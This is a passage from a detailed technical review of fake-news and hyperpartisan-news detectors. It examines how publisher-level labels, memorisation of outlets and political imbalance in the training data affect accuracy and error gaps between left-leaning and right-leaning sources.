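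*SemEval-2019 Task 4* (Kiesel, Mestre and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition that deliberately merged left and right into one hyperpartisan class because of this finding. Its organisers included some of the same researchers. Forty-two teams took part, and the best accuracy was 82.2% on articles that people had labelled one by one and 70.6% on articles labelled by publisher. Half the articles in both test sets were hyperpartisan, and no publisher appeared in both training and test sets. The paper doesn't report separate scores for left and right, so a detector that worked on only one side would be hard to spot.

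Later work has mostly kept the merged class. *Embedding-Based Approaches to Hyperpartisan News Detection* (Mohan, 2025) reports about 92% accuracy using numerical representations from a large language model, compared with about 83% for an earlier system. The prompts in *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* (2025) also offer a choice between "neutral" and "hyperpartisan".

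High scores on the nine publishers are also weak evidence of accuracy on others. In *From Fake to Hyperpartisan News Detection Using Domain Adaptation*, Smădu, Echim and colleagues (2023) report 96.9% accuracy for RoBERTa on the BuzzFeed-Webis corpus, but they don't mention keeping publishers separate between training and test data. RoBERTa reached 62.1% on the competition's publisher-labelled articles, and training it on the BuzzFeed-Webis corpus first raised this only to 62.3%.

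### True against false

Potthast and colleagues used only the hyperpartisan publishers for the fake news test, since the mainstream ones had published almost no fake articles. Removing the non-factual articles left 749, of which 291 (39%) were fake. The researchers trained one general detector on both sides together and a separate detector for each side.

The general style detector had an F1 of 0.41 for the fake class, and the separate style detectors 0.46. The corresponding word-count detectors scored 0.44 and 0.46. Flagging every article as fake would have scored 0.56. F1 makes that strategy look somewhat better than it is, since its balanced accuracy is only 50%, but the detectors' balanced accuracy was hardly higher. It was 52.5% for the general style detector, 54% for the separate style detectors, and 55.5% for the separate word-count detectors. The 2018 version reports the same figures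 and concludes that style-based fake news detection does not work.

That may be too general a conclusion from 749 articles, some of them labelled fake because of their headlines. But it explains why this corpus can't show whether fake news detection transfers between the left and the right. Potthast and colleagues never trained a fake news detector on one side and tested it on the other, and their detectors were already so close to guessing on familiar politics that performance would have had very little room to drop.

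They suggest using the hyperpartisan detector as a filter instead, to direct human fact-checkers to likely sources of fake news. After training on both sides, it recognises 89% of hyperpartisan articles. If it flags true and false ones equally often, it would catch most of the 291 fakes, but also about 408 of the 458 mostly true articles from the same publishers. Those 408 are false positives when each article is labelled individually, but would count as correct detections if the labels were assigned by publisher and all six hyperpartisan publishers were rated unreliable.

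## Links shared in the 2016 election: unseen publishers and unequal errors

Nine publishers are too few to show how a detector treats left-leaning and right-leaning outlets in general. In *Toward a Better Performance Evaluation Framework for Fake News Classification*, Bozarth and Budak (2020) tested five published detectors on articles from 1,390 news sites that people linked to on Twitter during the 2016 presidential campaign. They measured how well the detectors worked on sites missing from the training data, and whether the detectors made more mistakes on one political side than on the other. The study shows unequal errors on unseen publishers, but because the training data contained outlets from both sides, it doesn't show whether a detector trained on one side works on the other.

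### Five detectors and two datasets

Bozarth and Budak reviewed 23 detectors and narrowed them to five that they could run. They excluded one that analysed the HTML code of web pages, partly because its AUC was 0.92 on the sites it had trained on but only 0.69 on others.

| Detector | What it uses | How it classifies |
|---|---|---|
| RDEL | TF-IDF values of frequent words and two-word phrases in the title and body, and the similarity between title and body | Neural network |
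| BTC | 70 measures of style and psychology, locations in the text, and the sum of the article's word vectors (lists of numbers that represent each word's typical contexts) | AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers |
| NELA | 122 measures of style, emotion and complexity, such as exclamation marks, pronouns and readability | Random forest |
| CSI | The wording and timing of tweets about the article, and which users share the same articles | Neural network |
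| HOAX | Which users shared the article | Spreads labels through the network of users and articles |

The main dataset, Election-2016, contains the articles linked in daily samples of 5,000 tweets mentioning Trump and 5,000 mentioning Clinton. The other, NELA-GT (not the detector with a similar name), contains everything that 130 sites put in their news feeds over several months of 2018. In both, each article has the label that Media Bias/Fact Check gave its publisher. NELA-GT includes no tweets, so Bozarth and Budak could run CSI and HOAX only on the election data.

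| | Election-2016 | NELA-GT |
|---|---|---|
| News sites | 1,390 | 130 |
| Fake news sites | 335 | 38 |
| Articles | 231,600 | 304,100 |
| Articles from fake news sites | 31,300 (13.5%) | 37,400 (12.3%) |
| Median articles per site | 13 | 1,120 |

### Familiar and unfamiliar publishers

Bozarth and Budak tested the detectors in three ways. For random folds, they randomly divided the articles into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four. For later dates, they picked ten dates at random and, for each one, trained on earlier articles and tested on later ones. For unseen domains, they trained on articles from a random 90% of the sites and tested on articles from the other 10%, repeating this ten times.

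On NELA-GT, RDEL's AUC was 0.97 with random folds and 0.72 on unseen domains, where guessing would score 0.50. BTC showed a similar pattern.

The likely reason is house style. Bozarth and Budak had deleted about 4,100 names of news sites from the texts, but other features can still identify an outlet, such as the *New York Times* calling the president "Mr." With random folds, RDEL typically trains on about 900 articles from a NELA-GT site before it classifies the rest. If "Mr." is common in one large reliable outlet and rare elsewhere, RDEL can learn to treat it as a sign of reliability. That helps with every test article from the same outlet, but it doesn't help with an unseen outlet that never writes "Mr.", and it makes RDEL more likely to misclassify an unseen hoax site that does.

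NELA has no separate feature for each word, and many outlets have similar readability or average word length, so it has fewer ways to identify a particular outlet. On the election data, its AUC was 0.80 with random folds and 0.73 on unseen domains. It was 0.82 on later dates, but that test mostly uses new stories from outlets in the training data.

The datasets partly explain why RDEL lost 25 points and NELA lost 7. A detector has far less chance to learn an outlet's habits from 13 articles than from 1,120. This may also help explain why BTC's AUC with random folds was 0.96 on NELA-GT and only 0.78 on the election data. Another reason, Bozarth and Budak suggest, is that fake and reliable articles are harder to tell apart when nearly all are about the same two candidates.

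*Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* gives more direct evidence, also from the 2018 NELA-GT collection. The table shows accuracy on balanced data, where guessing gives 50%. The last column is for the test with shuffled labels, which a model can only memorise.

| Model and input | Random split | Publisher split | Random split, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, titles only | 77.5% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
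| RoBERTa, titles only | 85.2% | 70.4% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa, titles and articles | 96.9% | 80.4% | 95.0% |

All three models lost more than 10 points when the training and test sites did not overlap. Even the simplest model could learn meaningless labels fairly well from titles alone.

On unseen sites, words from sports news were typical of the titles that RoBERTa classified correctly, while words from political news were typical of those it got wrong. The average accuracy of 80.4% therefore probably overstates how well it classifies political articles. Taking a majority vote over all of a site's articles raised accuracy to 85.1%, but the vote was less reliable for sites with fewer than 100 articles. Most sites in the election data have far fewer than that, as would a newly created hoax site.

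Verhoeven and colleagues found less evidence of memorisation in a larger and more varied collection. When they trained their model to name an article's publisher, its MCC was only 0.18, compared with 0.46 for predicting reliability. They conclude that recognising publishers cannot fully explain how the model predicts reliability. That seems right, but naming the publisher is also a much harder task, since a model that mistakes one reliable newspaper for another still gets the reliability label right. BERT did far better at naming outlets when Baly and colleagues gave it only 73 to choose from, so the risk of memorisation is probably greatest in datasets with few publishers and many articles from each.

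*Do All Good Actors Look The Same?* (2020) found that text-based models had trouble mainly with unreliable sources they had not seen in training, and attributed this partly to the wide range of writing styles among those sources.

Publisher splits are now a common precaution. *TRACE* (2025), a system that scores the reliability of web pages, uses one so that the model will learn from content instead of memorising sources. But the split only stops memorisation from raising the test score. The model can still learn the habits of its training outlets, and will then do worse on the test.

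### More false alarms on the right

Bozarth and Budak compared the two political sides using the unseen-domain tests on the election data. All five detectors had a higher false-positive rate for credible right-leaning sites than for credible left-leaning ones. The difference remained statistically significant for every detector except NELA after a Holm-Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter standard when researchers run several tests.

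These tests probably overstate significance somewhat, because they treat the ten draws as independent even though any two share most of their training sites. The error rates are also calculated per article, so a few prolific outlets can dominate them. On NELA-GT the differences were mostly not significant, but each of its test sets had only about 13 sites.

HOAX had the highest F1 of the five, at 0.42, compared with about 0.24 for flagging every article. Its false-positive rate was 40 percentage points higher for credible right-leaning sites than for credible left-leaning ones, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 40% of the articles from the credible right-leaning sites. Its false-negative rate was 57 points higher for left-leaning fake news sites than for right-leaning ones, so it must have missed at least 57% of the articles from the left-leaning fake news sites. A detector that classified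 articles only by their politics, flagging everything on the right and nothing on the left, would have gaps of 100 points, roughly twice as large as HOAX's.

The algorithm makes this easy to understand. As Tacchini, Ballarin and colleagues (2017), in *Some Like it Hoax*, describe it, articles labelled reliable have a score of +1, articles labelled fake have −1 and all others start at 0. Each user then gets the score

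(a − b) / (a + b)

where a is 5.01 plus the sum of the positive scores among the articles the user shared, and b is 5 plus the sum of the negative ones, with the minus signs dropped. The algorithm scores each unlabelled article from its users' scores in the same way, starting both sums at 5. It repeats the two steps five times and flags articles whose final score is below zero.

A user who has shared four fake articles and two reliable ones has a score of (7.01 − 9) / 16.01, or −0.12. If 20 such users share an article from an unknown site, the article's score after the first round is −0.20, and HOAX is on course to flag it. If the sharers are instead 20 users who have each shared five reliable articles and one fake, the article scores +0.33. Because HOAX ignores the text, it will flag a credible right-leaning site if the site's readers also share a lot of fake news, and pass a left-leaning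 hoax site if its readers otherwise share reliable news.

Relying on readers also made the AUCs of HOAX and CSI vary less across the three tests than those of RDEL and BTC, because an unknown site may still have familiar readers. Publisher identity can still improve accuracy. *Identifying Fake News from Twitter Sharing Data* (2019) reports about 90% accuracy for the same algorithm, and more than 95% when it also links each article to its publisher.

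Tacchini and colleagues originally reported 99.4% accuracy for HOAX on 15,500 Facebook posts, using likes instead of shares. The posts came from 32 pages about either science or conspiracy theories, and each post took its label from its page. Of the users who liked at least two posts, 95% liked only one kind, so telling the two audiences apart was nearly enough to get the labels right. In an election, both audiences share fake as well as reliable news, and the same method is much less accurate. Other detectors built on user networks risk a similar drop in accuracy.

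NELA treated the two sides more evenly. Its F1 was 0.39, with gaps of 10 points for false positives and 0 for false negatives. The zero may only mean that the difference was not significant, since the charts of error rates omit such differences. Bozarth and Budak suggest that giving up 0.03 of F1 may be worthwhile for a much smaller political gap. NELA's reliance on style may explain the smaller gap. The style detector of Potthast and colleagues often mistook left-wing articles for right-wing ones, and a detector that can barely recognise an article's politics can't rely on them much when judging whether the article is fake.

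The gaps also matter for tests that leave one side out of training. *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (2026) trains on left-leaning mainstream outlets and keeps right-leaning ones for validation and testing. If a detector wrongly flags many credible right-leaning outlets in a test like this, some of those errors might have occurred even with right-leaning outlets in training.

### Possible causes of the gap

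One explanation Bozarth and Budak offer is that detectors have too few left-leaning fake news sites to learn from. Other collections have the same imbalance. In *Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election* (2018), Media Bias/Fact Check rated every site in the final "fake news" category between right and extreme right. *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024) describes a list of 3,211 news sites in which the unreliable sites with a political rating are overwhelmingly extreme right. *Detection and Discovery of Misinformation Sources using Attributed Webgraphs* (2024) warns that programs trained on such lists may single out conservative sites.

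The proportion of fakes on each side matters as well as their number. Suppose half the right-leaning articles in the training data are fake, but only 5% of the left-leaning ones. If an article's wording reveals only its politics, the best estimate is that a right-leaning article has a 50% chance of being fake and a left-leaning one has a 5% chance. A detector that learns this will need much stronger evidence to flag a left-leaning article, so it will make more false positives on the right and more false negatives on the left, as HOAX did.

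The results of Verhoeven and colleagues don't fit this explanation. Right-leaning outlets were also far more common among the unreliable ones in their training data, and their model also made more false positives on the right. After adjusting for factors such as the number of training articles, they estimate that it misclassified 21% of articles from reliable right-leaning outlets, compared with 14% on the left and 7% in the centre. But it also missed more of the unreliable articles on the right, recognising 31% of articles from right-leaning "Questionable" outlets and 46% from left-leaning ones. The model was therefore worse at telling reliable from unreliable outlets on the right, even though the test included outlets it had trained on. If it had simply associated the right with fake news, it would have caught more of the unreliable articles there.

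Traditional right-leaning outlets and fake news sites may publish similar material. Bozarth and Budak cite *Network Propaganda*, a 2018 book by Benkler, Faris and Roberts, which argues that some traditional right-leaning outlets repeated and amplified false claims that had started on fake news sites. A detector that flags such an article may be correct, in which case the article's label is wrong and a correct result is counted as a false positive.

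Topic may also contribute. In the test on later dates, the text-based detectors and HOAX flagged credible articles about scandals more often than credible articles about policy or the election itself. In *Higher Ground?*, a study of tweets from the same campaign, Bozarth, Saraf and Budak (2020) found that fake news sites devoted about 10% of their articles to Hillary Clinton's emails, twice the share at traditional outlets. A detector could therefore learn to treat the subject as a sign of fake news. Credible right-leaning outlets probably covered the emails more than credible left-leaning ones did. If so, this shortcut would produce more false positives on the right, though neither study tested that.

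Bozarth and Budak also did not separate the effect of a site's politics from the effects of its size and age. Every detector except HOAX had a higher false-positive rate for credible sites with little traffic, and BTC and HOAX had a higher rate for sites no more than three years old. If the credible right-leaning sites in the data tend to be smaller or newer, some of the gap may be due to size or age rather than politics.

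It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from faulty labels. Bozarth and colleagues compared five lists of fake news sites, including Media Bias/Fact Check's. Nearly half of the 1,884 sites were on only one list, and just 5.7% were on all five. On four of the lists, a site's political leaning did not predict whether it was included. This is some evidence against political bias in any one of them, but the comparison covered only sites on at least one list, so it would not reveal a bias common to all five.

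Much of the disagreement concerned outlets with a mixed record. The share of news tweets that linked to fake news ranged from 1.3% to more than 40%, depending on the lists and on whether such outlets counted as fake. Verhoeven and colleagues read 157 articles from their own collection and judged 30 not credible. Four of the 30 came from outlets labelled reliable, all of which Media Bias/Fact Check had rated "mixed" or lower for factual reporting. Four articles are too few to show whether right-leaning outlets labelled reliable publish such articles more often than left-leaning ones. To find out, researchers would have to check each article that detectors flagged on credible right-leaning sites, but Bozarth and Budak had only publisher labels.

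## News from 488 publishers: holding out the left or the right

In a test that the election study lacks, Verhoeven and colleagues removed every left-leaning outlet from a detector's training data and tested it on those outlets, then did the same with the right. They used 488 publishers, compared with Potthast and colleagues' nine, and their detector predicted whether an article's publisher is reliable, not whether it is partisan. The detector did worse on whichever side was excluded from training, and much worse when that side was the right. But right-leaning outlets are difficult even for a detector that has trained on them, and far more of the right-leaning test articles than the left-leaning ones appear to be unreliable, so a failure to transfer can explain only part of the drop.

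### The misinfo-general collection

Verhoeven and colleagues first posted their paper in 2024 and, after several revisions, published the final version in *Computational Linguistics* in July 2026. Their dataset, misinfo-general, combines six yearly collections of English-language news from 2017 to 2022, all from the NELA series, from which Bozarth and Budak also took their 2018 news articles. According to the *Dataset Card for misinfo-general*, the collections originally held 7.24 million articles. Removing duplicates and low-quality texts left 4.16 million, or about 8,500 per publisher on average, while the median site in the 2016 election data had 13 articles.

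To make publishers harder to recognise, the researchers replaced every reference to an article's own publisher with a neutral marker. They did the same with web addresses and Twitter handles, but left references to other publishers in place. The marker still shows that an article names its own outlet. This may be more common in newsrooms that do their own interviews, so the marker could be a weak clue.

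Each article has the label that Media Bias/Fact Check gave its publisher. The ratings date from September 2024, even for articles published in 2017. The *Dataset Card for misinfo-general* notes that ratings seldom change, but an outlet that became less reliable after 2017 would have the wrong label on its early articles.

The political groups also come from Media Bias/Fact Check, and they are broad. In an example from the *Dataset Card for misinfo-general*, the first left-leaning articles of 2020 include a *Democracy Now!* piece about Eleanor Roosevelt and a New Year's greeting from the *Daily Record*, a Scottish tabloid. A detector that fails on left-leaning outlets may therefore be failing on British local news as well as on American left-wing politics. Because mildly partisan outlets count as centre, a detector trained without the right-leaning group is still trained on some moderately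 conservative news, and it might do worse without that news.

The detector is based on DeBERTa-v3, a Microsoft language model similar to BERT. Verhoeven and colleagues left most of its weights unchanged during training, which saves computing time and probably limits how much the model can memorise about each outlet. Training all the weights could produce different scores. They also prompted large language models that they had not trained for the task, but all the scores below are for the trained detector.

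### Six kinds of unfamiliar news

Verhoeven and colleagues divided the data along six axes, each of which makes the test articles unfamiliar in a different way.

| Axis | Test articles | Training articles |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Articles from the same publishers in all other years | Articles from one year |
| Event | All articles with keywords related to the COVID-19 pandemic | Articles without those keywords |
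| Topic | The smallest groups of articles on similar topics | The larger groups |
| Publisher | The publishers with the fewest articles | The other publishers |
| Political bias | All left-leaning publishers, or all right-leaning ones | The opposite side and the centre |
| Misinformation type | All "Questionable" publishers, or all "Conspiracy/Pseudoscience" ones, plus some reliable articles | The other type, plus other reliable articles |

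They also made a random split for comparison. For each split, they aimed for 70% of the articles for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. The validation articles came from the same sources as the training articles, so tuning used no articles from the held-out side.

They repeated each split for each of the six years. This shows whether a result depends on the news of a particular year, but the six years are not independent tests of the effect of politics, because many of the same publishers appear year after year.

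The table gives the MCC for both political tests and for three others that help interpret them. "Familiar sources" means the test articles come from the same sources as the training data.

| Left out of training | MCC, familiar sources | MCC, held-out articles | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishers with the fewest articles | 0.48 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| Smallest topics | 0.46 | 0.38 | −0.08 |
| COVID-19 | 0.43 | 0.46 | +0.03 |
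| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 | −0.19 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 | −0.37 |

The detector performed well on news about the pandemic, even though the news articles it was trained on contained nothing about it. A major new subject therefore need not make a detector less reliable when the publishers are familiar. But one event does not show that this holds for new events in general, and misinformation about COVID-19 may have been unusually easy to recognise.

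The detector's score drops by 0.11 on publishers it wasn't trained on. The outlets on a held-out political side are also new to it, so we can subtract 0.11 from the political losses, which leaves 0.08 for the left and 0.26 for the right. This correction is rough because the publisher test holds out the outlets with the fewest articles, while the political tests hold out large and small outlets alike.

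### A different share of unreliable news

When the right was held out, the F1 score for the reliable class fell from 0.95 to 0.60, and the score for the unreliable class fell from 0.58 to 0.26. Both scores depend on the share of unreliable articles. Verhoeven and colleagues state that this share is about the same in the training and test data for the political splits. The *Dataset Card for misinfo-general* describes these splits as stratified (balanced) over Media Bias/Fact Check's labels. But if all the right-leaning articles go into the test set, their mix of labels is fixed, and the shares can match only if researchers discard some articles. The published scores suggest the training and test shares are very different.

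The scores contain enough information to check this. Let E be the share of all test articles that the detector gets wrong, and c the share that belong to one class and that it gets right. The F1 score for that class is

F1 = 2c / (2c + E)

which rearranges to

c = E × F1 / (2(1 − F1))

With the right held out, an F1 of 0.60 gives c = 0.75E for the reliable class, and an F1 of 0.26 gives c = 0.176E for the unreliable class. The shares of correct and incorrect verdicts add up to 1, so 1.926E = 1 and E is 0.52, meaning the detector got 52% of the articles wrong. Reliable articles it correctly passed make up 39% of the test set, and unreliable articles it correctly flagged make up 9%.

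The same calculation for familiar sources gives an error of only 9%. Articles correctly classified as reliable make up 85% of the test set, so at least 85% of the test articles are reliable.

The MCC narrows the split between false positives and false negatives to two possibilities, but the scores can't be used to choose between them, because swapping the two counts changes neither the MCC nor the F1 scores. When the right-leaning publishers are held out, either 60% of their articles are unreliable and the detector catches 15% of those while wrongly flagging 3% of the reliable ones, or 10% are unreliable and it catches 88% while wrongly flagging 57% of the reliable ones.

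The second answer would fit the statement that the shares match, but the article counts in Verhoeven and colleagues' appendix support the first, as do their other results. Even a detector trained on right-leaning "Questionable" outlets identified only an estimated 31% of those outlets' articles, so it would be strange if a detector not trained on them identified 88%.

The next table uses the first answer and the corresponding answer for familiar sources. Its last column shows what would have happened if the share of unreliable articles had changed but the detector's error rates had not. The shares and error rates are approximate because the published scores are rounded and presumably averaged over several years.

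| | Familiar sources | Held-out right | Held-out right with unchanged error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable articles in the test set | 14% | 60% | 60% |
| Unreliable articles caught | 46% | 15% | 46% |
| Reliable articles wrongly flagged | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| F1, reliable class | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| F1, unreliable class | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| MCC | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.48 |

The changed share of unreliable articles accounts for 0.25 of the 0.35 fall in F1 for the reliable class and about 0.08 of the 0.37 fall in MCC. F1 for the unreliable class would have risen slightly if the error rates had stayed the same, so its whole fall comes from the detector catching far fewer unreliable articles.

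The detector flags about 8% of articles from familiar sources and 10% of those from the held-out right, although unreliable articles are more than four times as common on the right. Few articles in its training data were unreliable, so its threshold may be too high for the right. Lowering the threshold would catch more unreliable articles but wrongly flag more reliable ones. Only a measure without a threshold, such as AUC, would show whether the detector also became worse at ranking unreliable articles above reliable ones, as Verma's did on unfamiliar topics.

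This error pattern is nearly the opposite of the one in the election study, where detectors trained on both sides wrongly flagged credible right-leaning sites more often than left-leaning ones. In this study, a detector trained without right-leaning news wrongly flags very little reliable news from the right, but passes about 85% of the articles from unreliable right-leaning outlets. A platform that leaves a community out of training may therefore rarely flag that community's reliable publishers by mistake, but miss most of its unreliable articles.

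### Right-leaning outlets are harder to classify

Verhoeven and colleagues trained no detector on right-leaning outlets alone, so the S(B,B) needed to calculate the transfer loss is missing. The nearest substitute is their regression, which estimates how a detector's accuracy depends on an outlet's politics, reliability and other characteristics. That detector was trained on the random split and had seen articles from all three political groups, usually including articles from the test outlets.

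| Outlets | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 86% | 93% | 79% |
| "Questionable" | 46% | 46% | 31% |
| Average of the two | 66% | 69.5% | 55% |

The average in the last row works like balanced accuracy, so guessing would score about 50%. The detector scored barely above that on right-leaning outlets, even though it had trained on them. Since that training rules out unfamiliar politics and unfamiliar publishers as the reason, something about right-leaning news, or about its labels, makes the two classes hard to separate.

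The scores on familiar sources also suggest that right-leaning outlets make the whole task harder. The detector scored 0.56 on articles like those it had trained on when right-leaning outlets were held out, and 0.49 when left-leaning ones were. Holding out the right raises the score from which the drop is measured. If the detector had started from 0.49 in both tests, the drop on the right would have been 0.30 instead of 0.37.

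Based on the reconstructed error rates, the detector trained without right-leaning articles has a balanced accuracy of about 56% on them (the average of 15% and 97%). The regression gives 55% for the detector whose training included them. Taken at face value, these figures mean that training on right-leaning articles brought no benefit and that the transfer loss is zero, which leaves no loss to attribute to politics.

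That conclusion would be too strong. The regression estimates accuracy for outlets that are alike in other respects, such as the number of training articles, while the 56% is not adjusted for such differences. "Questionable" also excludes conspiracy and pseudoscience sites, which the political test counts as unreliable. The detector trained on everything wrongly flags 21% of reliable right-leaning articles and catches 31% of the "Questionable" ones, while the one trained without the right flags hardly anything. When thresholds are that far apart, balanced accuracy can hide a real difference in how well the detectors rank articles. Still, difficulty probably accounts for much of the drop on the right, and the raw figure of 0.37 probably overstates the transfer loss by a lot.

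Holding out the left gives a smaller drop, 0.19, that is easier to interpret. In the regression, detection is only slightly worse for left-leaning outlets than for centrist ones, so their difficulty should explain less of the drop than it does for the right. Unfamiliar publishers may explain more than half of it, and a different share of unreliable articles might account for some of the small remainder.

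The dataset is large enough for a better test. Researchers could split the right-leaning publishers in half, train one detector on the first half and another on left-leaning publishers, and test both on the second half. If both training sets had the same number of articles and the same share of unreliable ones, the difference between the two scores would be the transfer loss. Researchers could repeat this with many different splits, which was impossible with three publishers on each side. Verhoeven and colleagues provide each outlet's political rating with the articles on request, so nobody would need to collect new labels.

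### How many publishers a detector needs

Leaving out the right also changes how many unreliable publishers remain. Verhoeven and colleagues tested the effect of publisher numbers directly by training the detector on progressively fewer publishers and comparing its scores on publishers it had and had not seen in training. The gap between the two scores was about 0.1 with all the training publishers and about 0.5 with only one reliable and one unreliable publisher.

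House style probably explains this too. When each class has only one publisher, anything that distinguishes the two outlets also predicts the label. Each added publisher with different habits makes some of those cues useless. Cues that still work across hundreds of outlets are more likely to be related to reliability, though they could also reflect another trait that many unreliable outlets share, such as strong partisanship.

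The ISOT corpus is close to the worst case because Reuters is its only reliable source. The 0.5 gap suggests that a high score on such a corpus is weak evidence of how well a detector works on other publishers.

The experiment may also help explain why the detector lost so much more on the right than on the left. Far more of the unreliable publishers lean right than left, so holding out the right removes many of the examples from which the detector could learn what unreliable news has in common. It then has to recognise a large and varied group of unreliable outlets after training on a small one. If so, the loss would come from a lack of variety in the training data, not from any difference between left-wing and right-wing falsehoods.

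One could check this by randomly removing unreliable publishers from both sides, as many in total as are removed when the right is held out. If the detector then did almost as badly on unseen right-leaning outlets, its poor performance would have little to do with politics. Verhoeven and colleagues varied the number of publishers and the political side in separate experiments, so their results don't separate the two effects.

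The model was poor at identifying an article's publisher (MCC 0.18), so memorisation probably inflates its reliability score on familiar sources less than it inflates the scores in smaller collections. This makes the score a better baseline for measuring a drop. The loss of 0.11 on unfamiliar publishers shows that the score is still somewhat inflated.

### The case for publisher labels

All these results depend on publisher labels. Verhoeven and colleagues defend using these labels by arguing that misinformation changes much faster than moderators can label individual articles. Publisher ratings also include information on politics and type of misinformation, which two of the six kinds of split require.

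The researchers manually checked 157 articles and judged 30 of them not credible. Of those 30, 26 came from outlets labelled unreliable, so in this small sample, articles that weren't credible rarely came from outlets labelled reliable.

The opposite error is a bigger concern, because unreliable outlets also publish much accurate news. In the BuzzFeed-Webis corpus, journalists rated 458 of the 749 factual articles from hyperpartisan publishers as mostly true. If all six publishers were labelled unreliable, a detector that judged every article correctly would flag only the 291 fake ones and score a recall of 39%. The detector's 46% recall on familiar sources therefore looks less poor, since some of its apparent misses are probably accurate articles that it was right to pass.

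Wrong labels of this kind do not easily explain why the right is harder. BuzzFeed's journalists found fake news in 45% of the articles with factual content from right-wing publishers and 27% of those from left-wing ones. If the same held in misinfo-general, the "unreliable" label would be correct more often on the right, and a detector that judged content well would catch more there. In fact, the detector caught fewer unreliable articles on the right. The BuzzFeed figures cover six publishers during one week in 2016, so they only hint that accurate articles in unreliable outlets are not the main cause.

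A bias in the ratings themselves would be harder to find. Media Bias/Fact Check supplies both the political groups and the reliability labels, and the *Dataset Card for misinfo-general* warns that the site's judgements reflect a narrow, US-centric point of view. If its reviewers were stricter with one side, similar articles would be labelled differently on the left and on the right. A detector trained on the left would then lose accuracy on the right even if it had learned the left's labels perfectly, and no split of these data would reveal why. Independent ratings of the same outlets could show whether both sides are held to the same standard. Checking whether a flagged article was actually false would require labels for individual articles.

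## Labels for single articles instead of whole publishers

*Misinformation Detection Algorithms and Fairness across Political Ideologies* (Park, Mergerson and colleagues, 2023) compares publishers' labels with trained coders' ratings of 1,000 individual political articles. The two nearly always agreed about politics but agreed about reliability only half the time. A test across political communities that uses publisher labels may therefore partly measure errors in the labels.

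### How the coders rated the articles

Article labels often come from fact-checking websites, which tend to pick claims for their relevance or popularity (*Construction of Large-Scale Misinformation Labeled Datasets from Social Media Discourse*, 2022). Park and colleagues instead drew 250 articles at a time from four groups of publishers: reliable left, unreliable left, reliable right, and unreliable right. All the articles date from the first ten days of February 2018.

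The publishers' political labels came from BuzzFeed, and their reliability labels came from NewsGuard, a company that scores news sites on nine criteria. A site that scores below 60 out of 100 counts as unreliable, according to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*. Some criteria have little to do with falsehood. *NELA-GT-2018* (2019) lists 12.5 points for handling the difference between news and opinion responsibly and 7.5 for clearly labelling advertising.

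The coders were a journalism professor and two doctoral students, one of them a former professional fact-checker. They compared each article's claims with fact-checking sites, primary sources and coverage in reputable outlets. They labeled an article "mostly true" if all its significant details were accurate and it presented opinion as opinion. They labeled it a "mix of true and false" if even one major claim was exaggerated, speculative or out of context, or if the headline was misleading.

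Two student coders first labelled a trial set of 110 articles. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.91 for political leaning and 0.73 for credibility. The credibility figure is respectable for this kind of judgement, since experts who rated the neutrality of news reports in *NewsBench* (2026) reached 0.72. The students then divided the 1,000 articles between them, so each final label is one person's judgement.

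Park and colleagues discarded 93 articles that weren't about US politics, 104 that were politically neutral and 97 that nobody could verify. Of the remaining 706, the coders rated 516 mostly true, 169 a mix and 21 mostly false. The mixed and mostly false articles form the fake class, which contains 20% of the left-leaning articles (78 of 395) and 36% of the right-leaning ones (112 of 311).

### Where the two kinds of label disagree

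CNN and NPR, which the study treats as centrist, supplied 44 of the 706 articles. Among the other 662, excluding neutral articles, the publisher's political leaning matched the article's 95% of the time. Counting the neutral articles as mismatches could lower that figure to about 82%. Even so, a publisher's politics are a reasonable guide to an article's politics, as Baly and colleagues also found with the AllSides ratings.

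NewsGuard's reliability labels for publishers matched the coders' labels for individual articles in only 51% of cases (340 of 662). NewsGuard rated the left-wing site Bipartisan Report unreliable, but the coders judged only 12 of its 76 articles fake, so the publisher label is wrong for the other 64. The coders also judged 32 of 79 articles fake from News Busters, a right-wing site that NewsGuard rated reliable.

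| Publishers | Publisher label | Articles | Judged fake by the coders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | Reliable | 139 | 16 (12%) |
| Left-leaning | Unreliable | 210 | 68 (32%) |
| Right-leaning | Reliable | 155 | 56 (36%) |
| Right-leaning | Unreliable | 158 | 50 (32%) |

The 51% match rate depends partly on how Park and colleagues chose the articles. They took equal numbers from reliable and unreliable publishers, whereas most collections contain far more from reliable ones. If only one article in seven came from an unreliable publisher and the shares of fakes stayed the same, publisher and article labels would match 69% of the time, but the publisher labels would be no more informative. The shares of fakes are a better measure of how informative those labels are. Of the articles from unreliable publishers, 32% were fake, compared with 24% of those from reliable ones.

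A stricter definition of "fake" might widen that difference, because nearly nine in ten of the fakes mix true and false content, and reputable outlets exaggerate too. The sample has only 21 mostly false articles, which is too few to test this. It is also narrow, covering ten days of news from 18 outlets. Coding errors are a less likely explanation for the mismatches, which affect half the sample. If there were only two classes, an alpha of 0.73 would mean that two coders disagreed on roughly one article in ten, far too few to explain them.

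Choosing another rating organisation would probably not have helped much. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings and found that they generally correlate highly. But even when raters agree about a publisher, their ratings can all be a poor guide to its individual articles.

Publisher ratings can also be right on average. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, had a language model rate 25,141 articles from 300 sites for accuracy, bias, propaganda and misleading titles, without telling it which site they came from. A simple classifier then used these ratings, giving more weight to recent articles, to predict whether Media Bias/Fact Check rated a site's credibility low, medium or high. It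 was right 88% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. One of its errors was Fox News, which is rated low. The only Fox article in the data was factual and neutral, so the classifier predicted high credibility. Training a detector on publisher labels would teach it to classify this article as fake.

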